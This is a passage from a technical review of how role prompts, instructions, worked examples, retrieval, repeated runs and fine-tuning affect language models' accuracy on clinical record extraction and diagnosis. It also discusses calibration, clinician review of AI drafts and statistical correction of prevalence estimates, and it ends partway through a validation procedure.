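The next experiment used the three smaller Qwen models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In each of its layers, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers. Liang and colleagues call each position in the list a neuron. They ran questions with and without a role and averaged each neuron's value over all the tokens. They selected the four layers that differed most between the two conditions and, within each, the 5% of neurons that differed most. They then set these neurons to zero, a technique called ablation, to measure how much the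 model's accuracy depended on them.

If the model reasoned in a distinct way as a resident (a doctor in specialist training), switching off the resident's neurons should harm its answers in that role more than switching off the medical student's neurons. Liang and colleagues found no significant difference between switching off the two sets for these two roles. Accuracy also fell by similar amounts when they switched off each role's own neurons. In the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the licensing questions fell by 6.0 points for the student, 5.1 for the resident and 4.6 for a Chinese doctor.

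The internal patterns for different doctor roles were also very similar, scoring 0.96 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 means identical structure. The differences between prompts with and without a role were largest in the early and middle layers and faded in the deeper ones.

#### What the ablation can show

Liang and colleagues conclude that roles mainly change a model's language style rather than its reasoning. Their experiment is reasonable evidence that the models don't reason differently when asked to act as different kinds of doctor, at least for these models and on examination questions. But it scored only the option the model chose, so it did not measure style. The ratings Xiao and colleagues collected are better evidence that roles change style more than accuracy.

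The roles in the ablation were all doctors or trainees. They might all lead the model to use a medical way of reasoning that it uses less without a role, and comparing the roles with one another would not reveal this. The method may also have picked out neurons that respond to the words of the role prompt itself, since the averages cover the whole text.

In a preliminary test, Liang and colleagues report an accuracy loss of 0.46, or 46 points, on the licensing questions, but their main results for the same settings show losses of about 5 points. They do not explain the difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

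The study did not include record extraction or triage, so it can't rule out that a role prompt shifts the criterion a model applies in triage. The ablation also did not include a frontier model.

### GPT-4's large gain on seizure descriptions

The strongest evidence that a role can improve accuracy is the 13.7-point gain that Dani and colleagues report when GPT-4 was prompted to act as an expert epileptologist. The role may have helped GPT-4 retrieve information from its training, or it may have changed which of several plausible answers GPT-4 gave.

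GPT-4's scores in the other roles suggest that the expert role changed which regions it tended to name. Dani and colleagues report in the earlier version of the study that it scored 38.4 as an AI assistant and 38.3 as a medical assistant. A program that always names the most common region, the temporal lobe, scores 38.2. GPT-4 may therefore have answered "temporal lobe" almost every time in those two roles, and the expert role may have made it choose other regions more often. This is a conjecture, because a different mixture of right and wrong answers could produce the same scores.

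At least one model seems to have behaved this way on nearly the same data. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, tested seven small open models on 1,268 seizure descriptions, of which 55.6% came from the temporal lobe. Without worked examples, GLM-4-9B had an F1 score of 39.73 when each region was weighted by its number of descriptions and 10.21 when all seven regions counted equally. Always answering "temporal lobe" would give these same two scores.

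The same study shows that a higher score may mean little. Qwen2.5-14B scored 51.9 on the first measure, close to GPT-4's 52.3 in the main test by Dani and colleagues, but only 21.2 when all regions counted equally. Many of the small models almost never identified the rarest regions correctly. Since 87% of the descriptions came from the temporal or frontal lobe, GPT-4 could have gained most of its 13.7 points by telling those two apart. Yuan and colleagues used the same role throughout, so their results do not show what the role contributed.

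#### Separating recall from preference

The models in the seizure study gave a likelihood for every region, and the region with the highest likelihood counted as the answer. The invented figures below show how a role could improve the answers without improving discrimination.

| Role | Lip-smacking (starts in the temporal lobe) | Pelvic thrusting (starts in the frontal lobe) |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | Temporal 80%, frontal 10% | Temporal 50%, frontal 40% |
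| Expert epileptologist | Temporal 70%, frontal 20% | Temporal 40%, frontal 50% |

As an AI assistant, the model answers "temporal" for both seizures and gets one right. As an expert, it gets both right. But the expert role only moves 10 points of likelihood from temporal to frontal for each seizure. With either role, the temporal likelihood is 30 points higher for lip-smacking than for pelvic thrusting, so the model distinguishes the two seizures equally well.

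Researchers could test for this by calculating how often the model assigns a higher temporal likelihood to a randomly chosen temporal seizure than to a randomly chosen seizure from another region, then doing the same for each of the other regions. If the expert role raises these figures, the model has become better at telling the seizures apart, as we would expect if its recall had improved. If the figures stay the same while accuracy rises, the role has probably changed only the model's tendency to choose some regions over others.

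A second check would try to achieve the same gain without the expert role. Researchers would use half of the descriptions to find the fixed correction for each region that makes the AI assistant's answers most accurate, then apply those corrections to the other half. If the corrected answers match those given in the expert role, a shift in preference is enough to explain the gain.

The prompt should also vary the order of the regions, in case the model favours a particular position. When Yuan and colleagues shuffled the regions across five runs and combined the answers, Phi-4's score fell from 52.5 to 41.7, while Mistral-7B's rose from 39.6 to 44.0. Identical descriptions should stay in the same half of the data. The set contains 154 groups of identical descriptions, and 66 of these groups have conflicting correct answers, so even perfect recall could not produce a perfect score.

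To test recall more directly, researchers could ask models which brain region lip-smacking usually indicates, repeating the question in fresh conversations under each role. They should include a prompt with no role and one with an irrelevant sentence, and use a current model as well as GPT-4. Dani and colleagues already have the likelihoods for their four roles, so they could make the first two checks without running a model again.

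## Other ways to improve accuracy: instructions, examples, retrieval and training

Other methods can supply facts and definitions that an expert role does not. An instruction can define a field, an example can show how to apply the definition, and retrieval can add a missing fact to the prompt. Further training can change the knowledge stored in the model. How much each method helps depends on why the model was making mistakes.

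### Three prompts for one field

Hospital arrival time shows how the methods differ. The invented record described earlier has four possible times: 14:02 (ambulance), 14:06 (registration), 14:11 (nurse) and 14:25 (doctor).

| Addition to the prompt | Example | Times still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are an expert cardiologist." | All four |
| Precise instruction | "Do not use the time when a doctor first saw the patient." | 14:02, 14:06 and 14:11 |
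| Supplied rule | "If the record gives no arrival time, enter the earliest time at which it places the patient at the hospital." | 14:02 |

The instruction prevents only the mistake its writer foresaw. The rule follows one in the American College of Cardiology's data dictionary. It leads to a single answer and keeps the data consistent between hospitals.

A rule can correct a misunderstanding of the field, but the model still has to find the ambulance crew's entry. The rule won't help if the model never received the relevant document or overlooked it.

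### Testing instructions one at a time

Schipper, Belgers and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, measured the effect of each addition to a prompt, including a role. They used Qwen2.5 14B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, to extract 16 signs and symptoms from a Dutch hospital's emergency reports on patients with abdominal pain. The base prompt named the symptom and listed the allowed answers. They tried each addition on 100 reports and kept it only for the symptoms where it helped.

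The role prompt was "You are a medical information extraction specialist". It raised accuracy by one percentage point for two of the 15 features tested, made no difference for nine and lowered accuracy for four. Accuracy fell most, from 91% to 74%, on whether the pain had moved to the lower right abdomen, a typical sign of appendicitis. Two other additions to the prompt also reduced accuracy on that question to below 80%, so the model may have been sensitive to any extra wording there.

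For the type of pain, such as stabbing or cramping, the role was the only addition the researchers kept. It had raised accuracy by one point on the first 100 reports but did not improve it on 236 new ones.

Explaining in the prompt how doctors write about a particular symptom helped more. The table compares a minimal prompt with a fuller one on the 236 new reports.

| Feature | Main addition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
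|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | Meaning of "N+" and "N−" | 74% to 91% | 93% to 97% |
| Frequent urination | Everyday descriptions of it | 57% to 86% | 100%, unchanged |
| Place where the abdomen hurts when pressed | Abbreviations and other names for each area | 76% to 87% | 96%, unchanged |
| Stool consistency | Synonyms | 70% to 83% | 98% to 96% |
| Constant pain or attacks | Synonyms, and words to ignore | 85% to 79% | 75% to 93% |
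| Sudden or gradual onset | Instruction to ignore when the pain began | 91% to 85% | 62% to 65% |
| Average of all 16 features | | 81.0% to 85.9% | 92.9% to 94.3% |

These averages understate the value of instructions, because the minimal prompt already contained the rules the researchers gave to two physicians doing the same task. One rule was to record a doubtful McBurney's sign (tenderness at a particular point in the lower right abdomen) as absent. Adding this rule raised the model's accuracy on that sign from 86% to 92% in the first 100 reports.

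The fuller prompt brought the model's sensitivity up to that of the better physician, but its specificity was still below the physicians' 98% or so, so it made more false entries. It did worst on the onset of pain, with an accuracy of 67%, compared with 96% and 98% for the physicians. In two cases that Schipper and colleagues examined, the report did not describe the onset, but the model entered "acute" or "gradual" despite an instruction in the prompt to answer "not reported".

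Better extraction also seemed to improve the predictions of a separate program for appendicitis. The chance that it ranked a patient with appendicitis above one without it rose from 87.1% to 91.1%, close to the 91.7% and 92.4% it achieved with the physicians' entries. The test covered only 68 patients, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

To improve accuracy much, an instruction has to explain something the model would otherwise misread. Li and colleagues tried a prompt that only named the most important fields of an ultrasound report, and it raised the score by less than two points.

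### Smaller questions and worked examples

*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of prompting 15 open models to extract data from about 4,000 pathology and radiology reports in Dutch, English and Czech. The most successful method, called a prompt graph, divides the task into linked questions. For example, the model might first answer whether the report describes a tumour, and give the tumour's grade only if the answer is yes.

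The prompt graph scored 12.7% higher than a plain prompt, compared with 8.2% for examples with step-by-step reasoning and 5.1% for three worked examples alone. The study's abstract also reports a 13% gain for worked examples, but the detailed results do not support that. The gains seem to come only from the model and task combinations where each method ranked first, so using one method everywhere would probably help less. A prompt graph took 37.6 seconds per report, compared with 4.5 seconds for worked examples.

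Model size mattered little above about four billion parameters. Small, medium and large general models averaged 0.77, 0.77 and 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, while tiny models averaged 0.57. The best scores varied much more between tasks, from 0.70 for Dutch reports on soft-tissue tumours to 0.95 for liver tumours. This comparison is rough because the tasks used different mixtures of measures.

Within a task, the definition of the field often limited the score. The best system scored 0.96 on the thickness of a melanoma, which a report usually states as a number. It scored only 0.48 on the reason for a pathology request in the Dutch soft-tissue reports, where agreement among the human readers was just 0.47. A better prompt can't make a model reliably reproduce an answer that trained people don't agree on. For the liver reports, Spaanderman and colleagues found gaps in the human annotations while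 writing the prompts, and revised both. The revisions may have contributed to the high score, although changing the reference answers can also make a model look better than it is.

#### Details copied from an example

An example in a prompt can introduce errors. Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite cancer specialists' treatment recommendations in plain German for patients. One version of the prompt had no examples, and the other included an expert-written sample for each part of the document.

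The samples raised the model's automatic scores for how closely its wording matched documents written by an oncologist, with median word overlap rising from 0.53 to 0.67. But when seven cancer specialists checked both versions for 25 patients, they found at least one critical error, meaning one that could harm the patient, in 10 of the 25 documents written with the samples and 5 of the 25 written without them.

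In six documents, the model copied details from the sample. It recommended a drug that was right for the sample patient but not for the actual one, gave the wrong approval status for a treatment, or cited clinical trials unrelated to the case. The automatic scores did not reveal these errors because they rewarded the expert's style, which the sample also supplied.

The doubling could be due to chance because the study had so few patients, and it tested drafting rather than extraction. The copied details are stronger evidence because they show directly how an example can cause errors. In extraction, a model could similarly copy the arrival time from a worked example into another patient's record. Testers can check for this by searching the output for values that occur only in the examples.

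### Retrieving similar cases

*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examples help more when they resemble the case at hand. Nine models had to decide whether a clinical text contained an error. Medically trained annotators had inserted an error into about half of the 925 test texts. For each text, a search program found the ten most similar texts in a collection with known answers and added them to the prompt.

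The counts below are for GPT-4.1. They follow from the published rates and may be off by one or two.

| Examples in the prompt | Errors found (of 475) | Correct texts flagged (of 450) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 305 | 125 | 68.1% |
| Ten chosen at random | 320 | 110 | 71.2% |
| Ten similar ones | 319 | 95 | 72.9% |

Giving GPT-4.1 similar examples instead of random ones prevented about 15 false alarms but did not help it notice more errors. This is a small but real improvement in telling correct texts from incorrect ones, because a model that had only become less willing to flag errors would also have missed more of them. In earlier research, two doctors who reviewed part of the same test set scored 79.6% and 71.6%.

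The benefit varied with the type of error. Using similar examples instead of random ones raised the share of treatment errors that GPT-4.1 found from 71% to 83%, but the share of management errors it found, such as an unsuitable next step, stayed at about 61%. Ahmed and colleagues explain that management errors often depend on information spread over several sentences. Similar cases can show a model what a correct treatment or abbreviation looks like, but the model still has to combine the details of the individual patient's case.

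When given similar examples, GPT-5 found about 95% of errors, but the published figures imply that it also flagged nearly half of the correct texts. A hospital that looked only at the share of errors found would badly underestimate the work of checking the model's alerts.

### Selecting guideline passages by line number

A model that has the right guideline in its prompt may still misquote it. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) prevented this by numbering the guideline's lines. The model returns only the numbers of the relevant lines, and an ordinary program prints those lines unchanged. The model therefore can't alter a dose, but it can still choose the wrong lines or leave one out.

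The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b on 96 questions about acute care at a London hospital. When the model selected lines from the guidelines, those lines contained 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers, compared with 85% when it had to copy out the sentences itself. The automatic comparison somewhat favours line selection, because the researchers had also built the reference answers by picking lines from the guidelines.

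Three clinicians from the research team then rated the answers without seeing the reference answers. They judged 62.5% of the line-number answers to be "just right" and found no major omissions. They also rated answers from a prompt that asked for the smallest safe set of sentences and made the model label the safety-critical ones. They found major omissions in 16.7% of these answers. Asking for the smallest set may have led the model to drop details the doctor needed, such as a second drug to protect the stomach.

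Line selection made answers longer, with an average of 109 words instead of 45. Answers were even longer with national guidelines of about 5,000 words, where GPT-5-mini returned an average of 441 words for reference answers of 28. In another method, the model first drafted an answer from memory, then searched the guideline for sentences that supported or corrected it. On these long documents, this method found more of the relevant terms in fewer words.

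### Repeating the request and comparing models

Repeating an extraction can reveal which values are unreliable. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested this in detail on research papers rather than clinical records. Seven recent models each extracted laboratory measurements from 18 papers on a heart muscle protein, processing each paper five times.

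Across the models, 76.4% of the values were right in all five runs, 4.4% were wrong in all five, and 19.2% changed between right and wrong. Repeating a question can expose the values that change, but not those that are wrong every time.

Taking the most frequent answer across five runs helped most with models whose answers varied from run to run. Kimi K2.6 averaged 82.5% in single runs and reached 89.0% when a question counted as correct if at least three of the five runs got it right. GPT-5.5 rose only from 95.7% to 96.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve.

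Comparing models also exposed mistakes in the reference data. When almost all the models disagreed with a reference value, the researchers went back to the papers and found errors, including a wrong temperature and a faulty conversion. Disagreement is therefore a good reason for a person to check a value. Models can also agree on a wrong answer, as they did in the ClinEdge study, so agreement is a weaker reason to skip the check.

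The study also supports writing detailed instructions for each field. The models extracted the two main numerical values correctly at least 99% of the time, but correctly identified which form of the protein was measured only 80.7% of the time. When Romanov and colleagues let the models write their own prompts, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.3%. Averaged across the models, accuracy fell most on the method of measurement, by 27.5 points, probably because the expert's prompt had explained how to interpret it.

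### Learning corrections from local prescriptions

Some application errors occur because a model follows a practice that is standard elsewhere. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how gpt-oss-120b read notes on children with epilepsy in Uganda and proposed three drug regimens for each visit. Neurologists who reviewed its reasoning found that it kept following Western prescribing habits that did not fit local practice. The researchers attribute the errors to these habits, "not missing medical knowledge".

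Their system, MANANA, learns corrections from past prescriptions without changing the model's weights. It uses the same model in three steps:

1. The model proposes three regimens for a visit.
2. A second request compares them with what the doctor prescribed and produces a possible lesson.
3. A third request adds a correction to the prompt only if lessons from at least two visits support it.

The last condition keeps one unusual child's case from becoming a general rule. The learning stage used 150 visits by 50 patients. One version of the system collects the corrections into a list of rules. The other turns them into instructions for separate requests, usually no more than five, each to find one kind of clinical detail.

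The table shows results for the second version at a centre whose records were not used for training. A visit counts as correct if any of the three proposals contains exactly the drugs the doctor prescribed.

| Visit | Basic prompt | Prompt refined with clinicians | MANANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit, one drug | 53.1% | 76.7% | 87.3% |
| Third visit, one drug | 58.4% | 83.8% | 93.2% |
| First visit, several drugs | 24.8% | 39.4% | 40.2% |
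| Third visit, several drugs | 30.4% | 54.0% | 69.8% |

For children on one drug, the clinicians' prompt produced more of the gain than the learned corrections. The corrections then added about 10 points, which suggests the clinicians had not anticipated every local difference. On first visits that ended with a combination of drugs, the corrections added almost nothing.

#### When MANANA defers to a specialist

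Rajesh and colleagues estimate confidence using the five prompts from the learning process that did best on a separate set of patients. Each prompt gives 0.85 points to the regimen it ranks first, 0.11 to the second and 0.04 to the third. A regimen's confidence is the weighted average of its points, with better prompts given more weight. Suppose the five prompts have equal weight, and four rank a regimen first while one ranks it second. Its confidence is then 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11, or about 0.70. If the clinic's threshold is 0.85, the case goes to a specialist.

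At the second centre, the top proposal matched the doctor's prescription in 75% of all cases. It matched in 95% of the half of cases with the most confident proposals, and in 99% of the most confident quarter. At the centre that supplied the training cases, the corresponding figures for new patients were 70%, 90% and 96%. The second centre's overall figure of 75% implies that proposals in the less confident half matched only about 55% of the time, so specialists would still have to handle many difficult cases.

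These figures measure agreement with the doctor, not whether the treatment worked. Local prescriptions also reflect shortages and cost, and a system that learns from them may keep recommending a second-best drug after a better one becomes available. The researchers chose the thresholds after the fact, so a clinic would have to set and test its own before use.

### Further training

Training on general medical material has generally not improved accuracy. The medical models tested by Spaanderman and colleagues averaged 0.73, compared with 0.77 for the small general models. On the Spanish residency examination, MedGemma did slightly worse than the general model it was built from.

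RareSeek-R1, a model for diagnosing rare diseases, had much more specific training. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, started from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They trained it first on 149,341 texts about rare diseases, including 48,852 records of patients with a confirmed diagnosis, and then on 17,477 worked examples of diagnostic reasoning. RareSeek-R1 can also retrieve facts from a database that links genes, symptoms and diseases.

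| Test cases | RareSeek-R1, first diagnosis correct | Best-known competitor reported |
|---|---|---|
| 4,306 records from the hospitals that supplied training data | 68.4% | OpenAI o1, 48.7% |
| 283 records from other hospitals | 71.9% | GPT-5, 57.8% |
| 1,197 public cases, mostly lists of findings | 39.2% | GPT-5, 35.3% |

The result at other hospitals matters most because it shows that the model learned more than the habits of the hospitals where it was trained. Its lead on the public cases is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

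The researchers gave other general and medical models the same two stages of training. On records from the original hospitals, the first stage raised average accuracy by 11.8% and the second by a further 9.5%. At other hospitals, the gains were 9.6% and 7.9%. Most of the benefit carried over to new hospitals and did not depend on one starting model. RareSeek-R1 may have succeeded where other medical models failed because its training closely matched its task, but the researchers did not compare that training with equally extensive training on general medicine.

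The model's accuracy fell from 68.4% with the full notes to 19.2% when it received only the symptoms and findings that a program had extracted from the hospital records. Yang and colleagues list genetic findings and responses to treatment among the clues that such extraction loses. Some notes may therefore have come close to stating the diagnosis, which would make the task easier than diagnosing a new patient.

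Training also left large gaps in accuracy between fields. RareSeek-R1 was right more than 80% of the time for rare tumours but only 28.6% for rare immune diseases. The study compared it with models from 2025 or earlier, so its lead over the frontier models of December 2026 is unknown.

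## Confidence, human review and the use of extracted features

Even with good instructions, a model puts some wrong values in a table, and they look just like the right ones. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a study of AI use among healthcare professionals, notes that these tools write fluently whether or not the content is correct. A hospital can look for errors by using the model's confidence or by having a person check the values. Both methods miss some errors, so the hospital also needs to estimate how many remain and how they affect its results.

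### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues compare expected scores to argue that accuracy scoring encourages guessing. For example, if a model has a 60% chance of being right about a patient's arrival time and "I don't know" scores 0, guessing has the higher expected score.

- Accuracy alone: a guess scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average.
- Three points off for a mistake: a guess scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average.

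Under the first rule, a model scores better by guessing than by abstaining, however unsure it is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

One proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. A hospital could choose its threshold in the same way. If the harm from a wrong value is nine times the benefit of the work saved by a correct automatic value, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

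Kalai and colleagues' argument is about incentives, and they did not train a model under the new rule to test whether it would abstain at the right times. Asking a model to abstain may not be enough. In the cardiac registry study by Matheson and colleagues, every prompt told the models to decline when unsure, but they declined only 4.9% of the time even on timing questions, their weakest category.

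### Confidence and wording in Finnish hospital records

Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested how well models' confidence matched their accuracy in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*. They ran 14 open models, all from 2025 or earlier, on the records of 183 people who had been screened or treated for breast cancer. The models received each record whole. An oncologist had answered up to 21 questions about each record, such as which breast was affected and whether the patient had drug treatment before surgery.

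The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, got 95.3% of 1,664 answers right. This figure is probably too favourable. The oncologist had labelled 1,927 answers twice, two months apart, and gave the same label only 87.4% of the time. The researchers dropped the answers whose labels changed, which removed many of the questions that even a specialist found hard.

To measure calibration, Saukkoriipi and colleagues had the models choose from a list of options and recorded the probability of each choice. The table shows five of the models. The last column gives the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of answers with similar confidence.

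| Model | Accuracy | Average gap (expected calibration error) | Overall tendency | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 12.3 points | Underconfident | 56.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 3.9 points | Slightly overconfident | 64.3 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.1% | 4.5 points | Slightly overconfident | 27.7 points |
| MedGemma 27B | 93.7% | 19.3 points | Underconfident | 70.7 points |
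| Gemma 3 4B | 72.5% | 23.8 points | Overconfident | 39.7 points |

The first four models are about equally accurate, but the same confidence threshold would work very differently for each. If a hospital had a person review every answer below 90% confidence, the reviewer would probably check many of MedGemma's correct answers needlessly.

A small average gap can also be misleading. Llama 3.3 has the smallest in the table, at 3.9 points, but its confidence was off by 64 points in one group of answers. That group can contain at most about 6% of the answers, since a larger one would have raised the average. It may still include many of the answers a hospital most wants to catch.

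A model's confidence also depends on the prompt. GPT-4's confidence rose when Dani and colleagues gave it the role of an expert epileptologist, so a confidence threshold chosen with one prompt may not suit another.

#### Asking the same question twice

An automatic grader marked 78 of Llama 3.1's answers as wrong. An oncologist reviewed them and judged that 15 were right, 15 contained clinically insignificant errors and 48 contained clinically significant errors. These 48 were 2.9% of all the answers.

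Saukkoriipi and colleagues also asked every question in a second wording with the same meaning. Llama 3.1's two answers agreed 97.3% of the time. In 16 cases (0.96%), one wording produced the right answer and the other a clinically significant error.

Comparing the two answers would therefore have exposed some of the 48 serious errors, but the published figures imply that the model made at least half of them with both wordings.

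### What doctors catch when they review drafts

The usual safeguard is for a clinician to read the model's output and sign it. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a randomised trial of this arrangement in a children's emergency department. Researchers assigned 153 children to receive either a discharge summary assembled from templates or one drafted by an open model and edited by a clinician. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

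Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that had no support in the record, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

Chance does not easily explain so large a difference. A plausible reason for it is that a doctor who has just examined a child may notice a claim about something that never happened, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation reads naturally, and the doctor has to go back to the original note to find it. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate. Many extraction errors, such as a wrong date or a wrong option from a list, are similarly hard to notice.

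Doctors missed some errors, but raters found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. With only 58 AI-assisted summaries, however, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 5%. Families understood the two kinds of summary about equally well, and the trial did not follow the children's health after discharge.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, so the size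 of the effect may differ with a real tool.

An error that gets past the reviewer can spread to later documents and come to look like an established fact. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) added diagnoses to patients' records and had a language model summarise the altered versions. A clinician judged that 14 of the 24 additions went beyond the evidence. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The sample was small, and only one clinician reviewed it.

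### Errors and costs without AI

People also make mistakes in records, so the fair comparison is with the documents and data hospitals produce now. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 real hospital stays, half with a summary drafted by GPT-4o-mini and half with the clinician's original. Twelve doctors who did not know which summaries were AI-drafted would have approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

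The children's trial shows that a doctor's approval does not prove a summary is accurate, but this comparison applied the same imperfect check to both kinds of summary. A South Korean study described by the urgent-care journal JUCM had a similar result. Emergency doctors' notes scored 4.38 out of 5 for correctness when written with AI help and 4.20 when written without it. The unedited AI drafts were slightly more complete than the versions doctors edited (4.34 against 4.23), so review can remove useful details as well as errors.

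Time savings are less certain. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025, 17 doctors wrote documents for six simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished each discharge summary about a minute sooner, but the confidence interval ran from two and a half minutes saved to half a minute lost. They took longer to finish referral letters.

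A model can save much less work if a person has to check everything it produces. Extraction is more promising because a hospital can check some fields fully and others only by sampling. To decide which fields need full checks, it needs to know how often the model is wrong on each one and how those errors affect the results.

### What errors do to a count of patients

Suppose a model searches 10,000 records for a feature that 5% of patients have. Assume it has a sensitivity of 85.9% and a specificity of 94.3%, the averages for the fuller prompt in the Dutch study of abdominal pain.

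| | Model enters "yes" | Model enters "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has the feature | 430 | 70 | 500 |
| Patient does not have it | 541 | 8,959 | 9,500 |
| Total | 971 | 9,029 | 10,000 |

The model is right about 94% of the patients. But it reports the feature in 9.7% of them, almost twice the true share, and only 44% of its positive answers are correct. If P is the true prevalence (the share of patients with the feature), Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the calculation is:

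apparent prevalence = Se × P + (1 − Sp) × (1 − P) = 0.859 × 0.05 + 0.057 × 0.95 ≈ 0.097

precision = Se × P / apparent prevalence = 0.04295 / 0.0971 ≈ 0.44

There are many false entries mainly because the group without the feature is so large, and 5.7% of 9,500 patients is more than 85.9% of 500. If 30% of patients had the feature, the same model's precision would be 87%. For very rare features, even a tiny false positive rate is too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of online content, gives the example of something present in 0.1% of items. If the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the other items, about half of its positive answers are false.

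#### Correcting the count

A researcher who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the apparent prevalence to the true one. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain its use:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0971 − 0.057) / 0.802, which recovers the true 5%. The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify the 541 patients the model flagged wrongly, so it can't correct the table's individual entries.

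Researchers already correct language models' output in similar ways. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to models that grade other models' answers. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of 2,977 British police logs, a model flagged signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of incidents. Using human checks to adjust for the model's errors lowered the estimate to 5.0%.

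The reliability of the corrected figure depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Edwards and colleagues give an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be close to zero or higher than the original 5.3%. Most of this uncertainty arises because the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV.

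#### Errors that differ between hospitals

The correction also assumes that the model makes errors at the same rate in the new records as in the records used to test it. Suppose two hospitals treat equal numbers of patients and the feature is present in 5% of patients at each. The model's sensitivity is 85.9% at both, but its specificity is 97.0% at hospital A and 91.6% at hospital B, perhaps because B's note template lists symptoms that the patient may not have. The average specificity is still 94.3%.

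| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Apparent prevalence | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Corrected with the average specificity | 1.8% | 8.2% |
| Corrected with each hospital's own specificity | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Correcting with the average makes the comparison between the hospitals less accurate. Hospital B seems to have 1.7 times as many affected patients as hospital A before the correction, and more than four times as many after it. The overall average of 5% is right, so a researcher who checked only that figure would not notice the problem.

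The same thing can happen with patient groups. Older patients often have longer records with more old diagnoses, which give a model more chances to enter a false "yes". Edwards and colleagues recommend separate sensitivity and specificity values for each group whose error rates differ. This requires enough checked records from every group.

### How many records to check

To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs this many patients who have the feature:

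n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139

If 5% of patients have the feature, finding 139 of them takes about 139 / 0.05 = 2,780 randomly chosen records. At ten minutes a record, that is about 460 hours of reading for one person. Reviewers can use the same records for many fields, but they would need about 13,900 records for a feature present in 1% of patients.

Testers can save work by checking one sample of the records the model flagged and another of those it did not. *Disease misclassification in electronic healthcare database studies* provides formulas for this. The formulas take the apparent prevalence and any two of sensitivity, specificity, precision and negative predictive value (the share of negative answers that are correct), and give the true prevalence and the other two measures.

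Reviewing a few hundred flagged records is enough for a fair estimate of precision, but missed cases are much harder to find. In the example of 10,000 patients, the model missed 70 cases among 9,029 unflagged records, so a reviewer would read about 128 of them for each missed case. A sample of 500 unflagged records would contain about four missed cases, too few for a reliable estimate of sensitivity.

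A short test with no errors also doesn't rule out a meaningful error rate. If a model's true error rate were e, the chance of it making no errors on 60 records would be (1 − e)^60. This falls to 5% when e is about 4.9%, so after 60 perfect records the error rate could still be nearly 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of records gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

### A procedure for using extracted fields

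These results suggest the following procedure for a hospital or research team.

1. Write a definition for each field and have two people apply it independently to the same records. If they often disagree, revise the definition before testing a model.
2. Test each field separately, using records from every hospital and major patient group that the data will cover. In the Finnish study, accuracy on whether treatment came before surgery ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% between models, a difference that an average over all the questions would partly hide.
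3. Compare the model's errors on each field with the disagreements between the two people. The registry study lacked this comparison.
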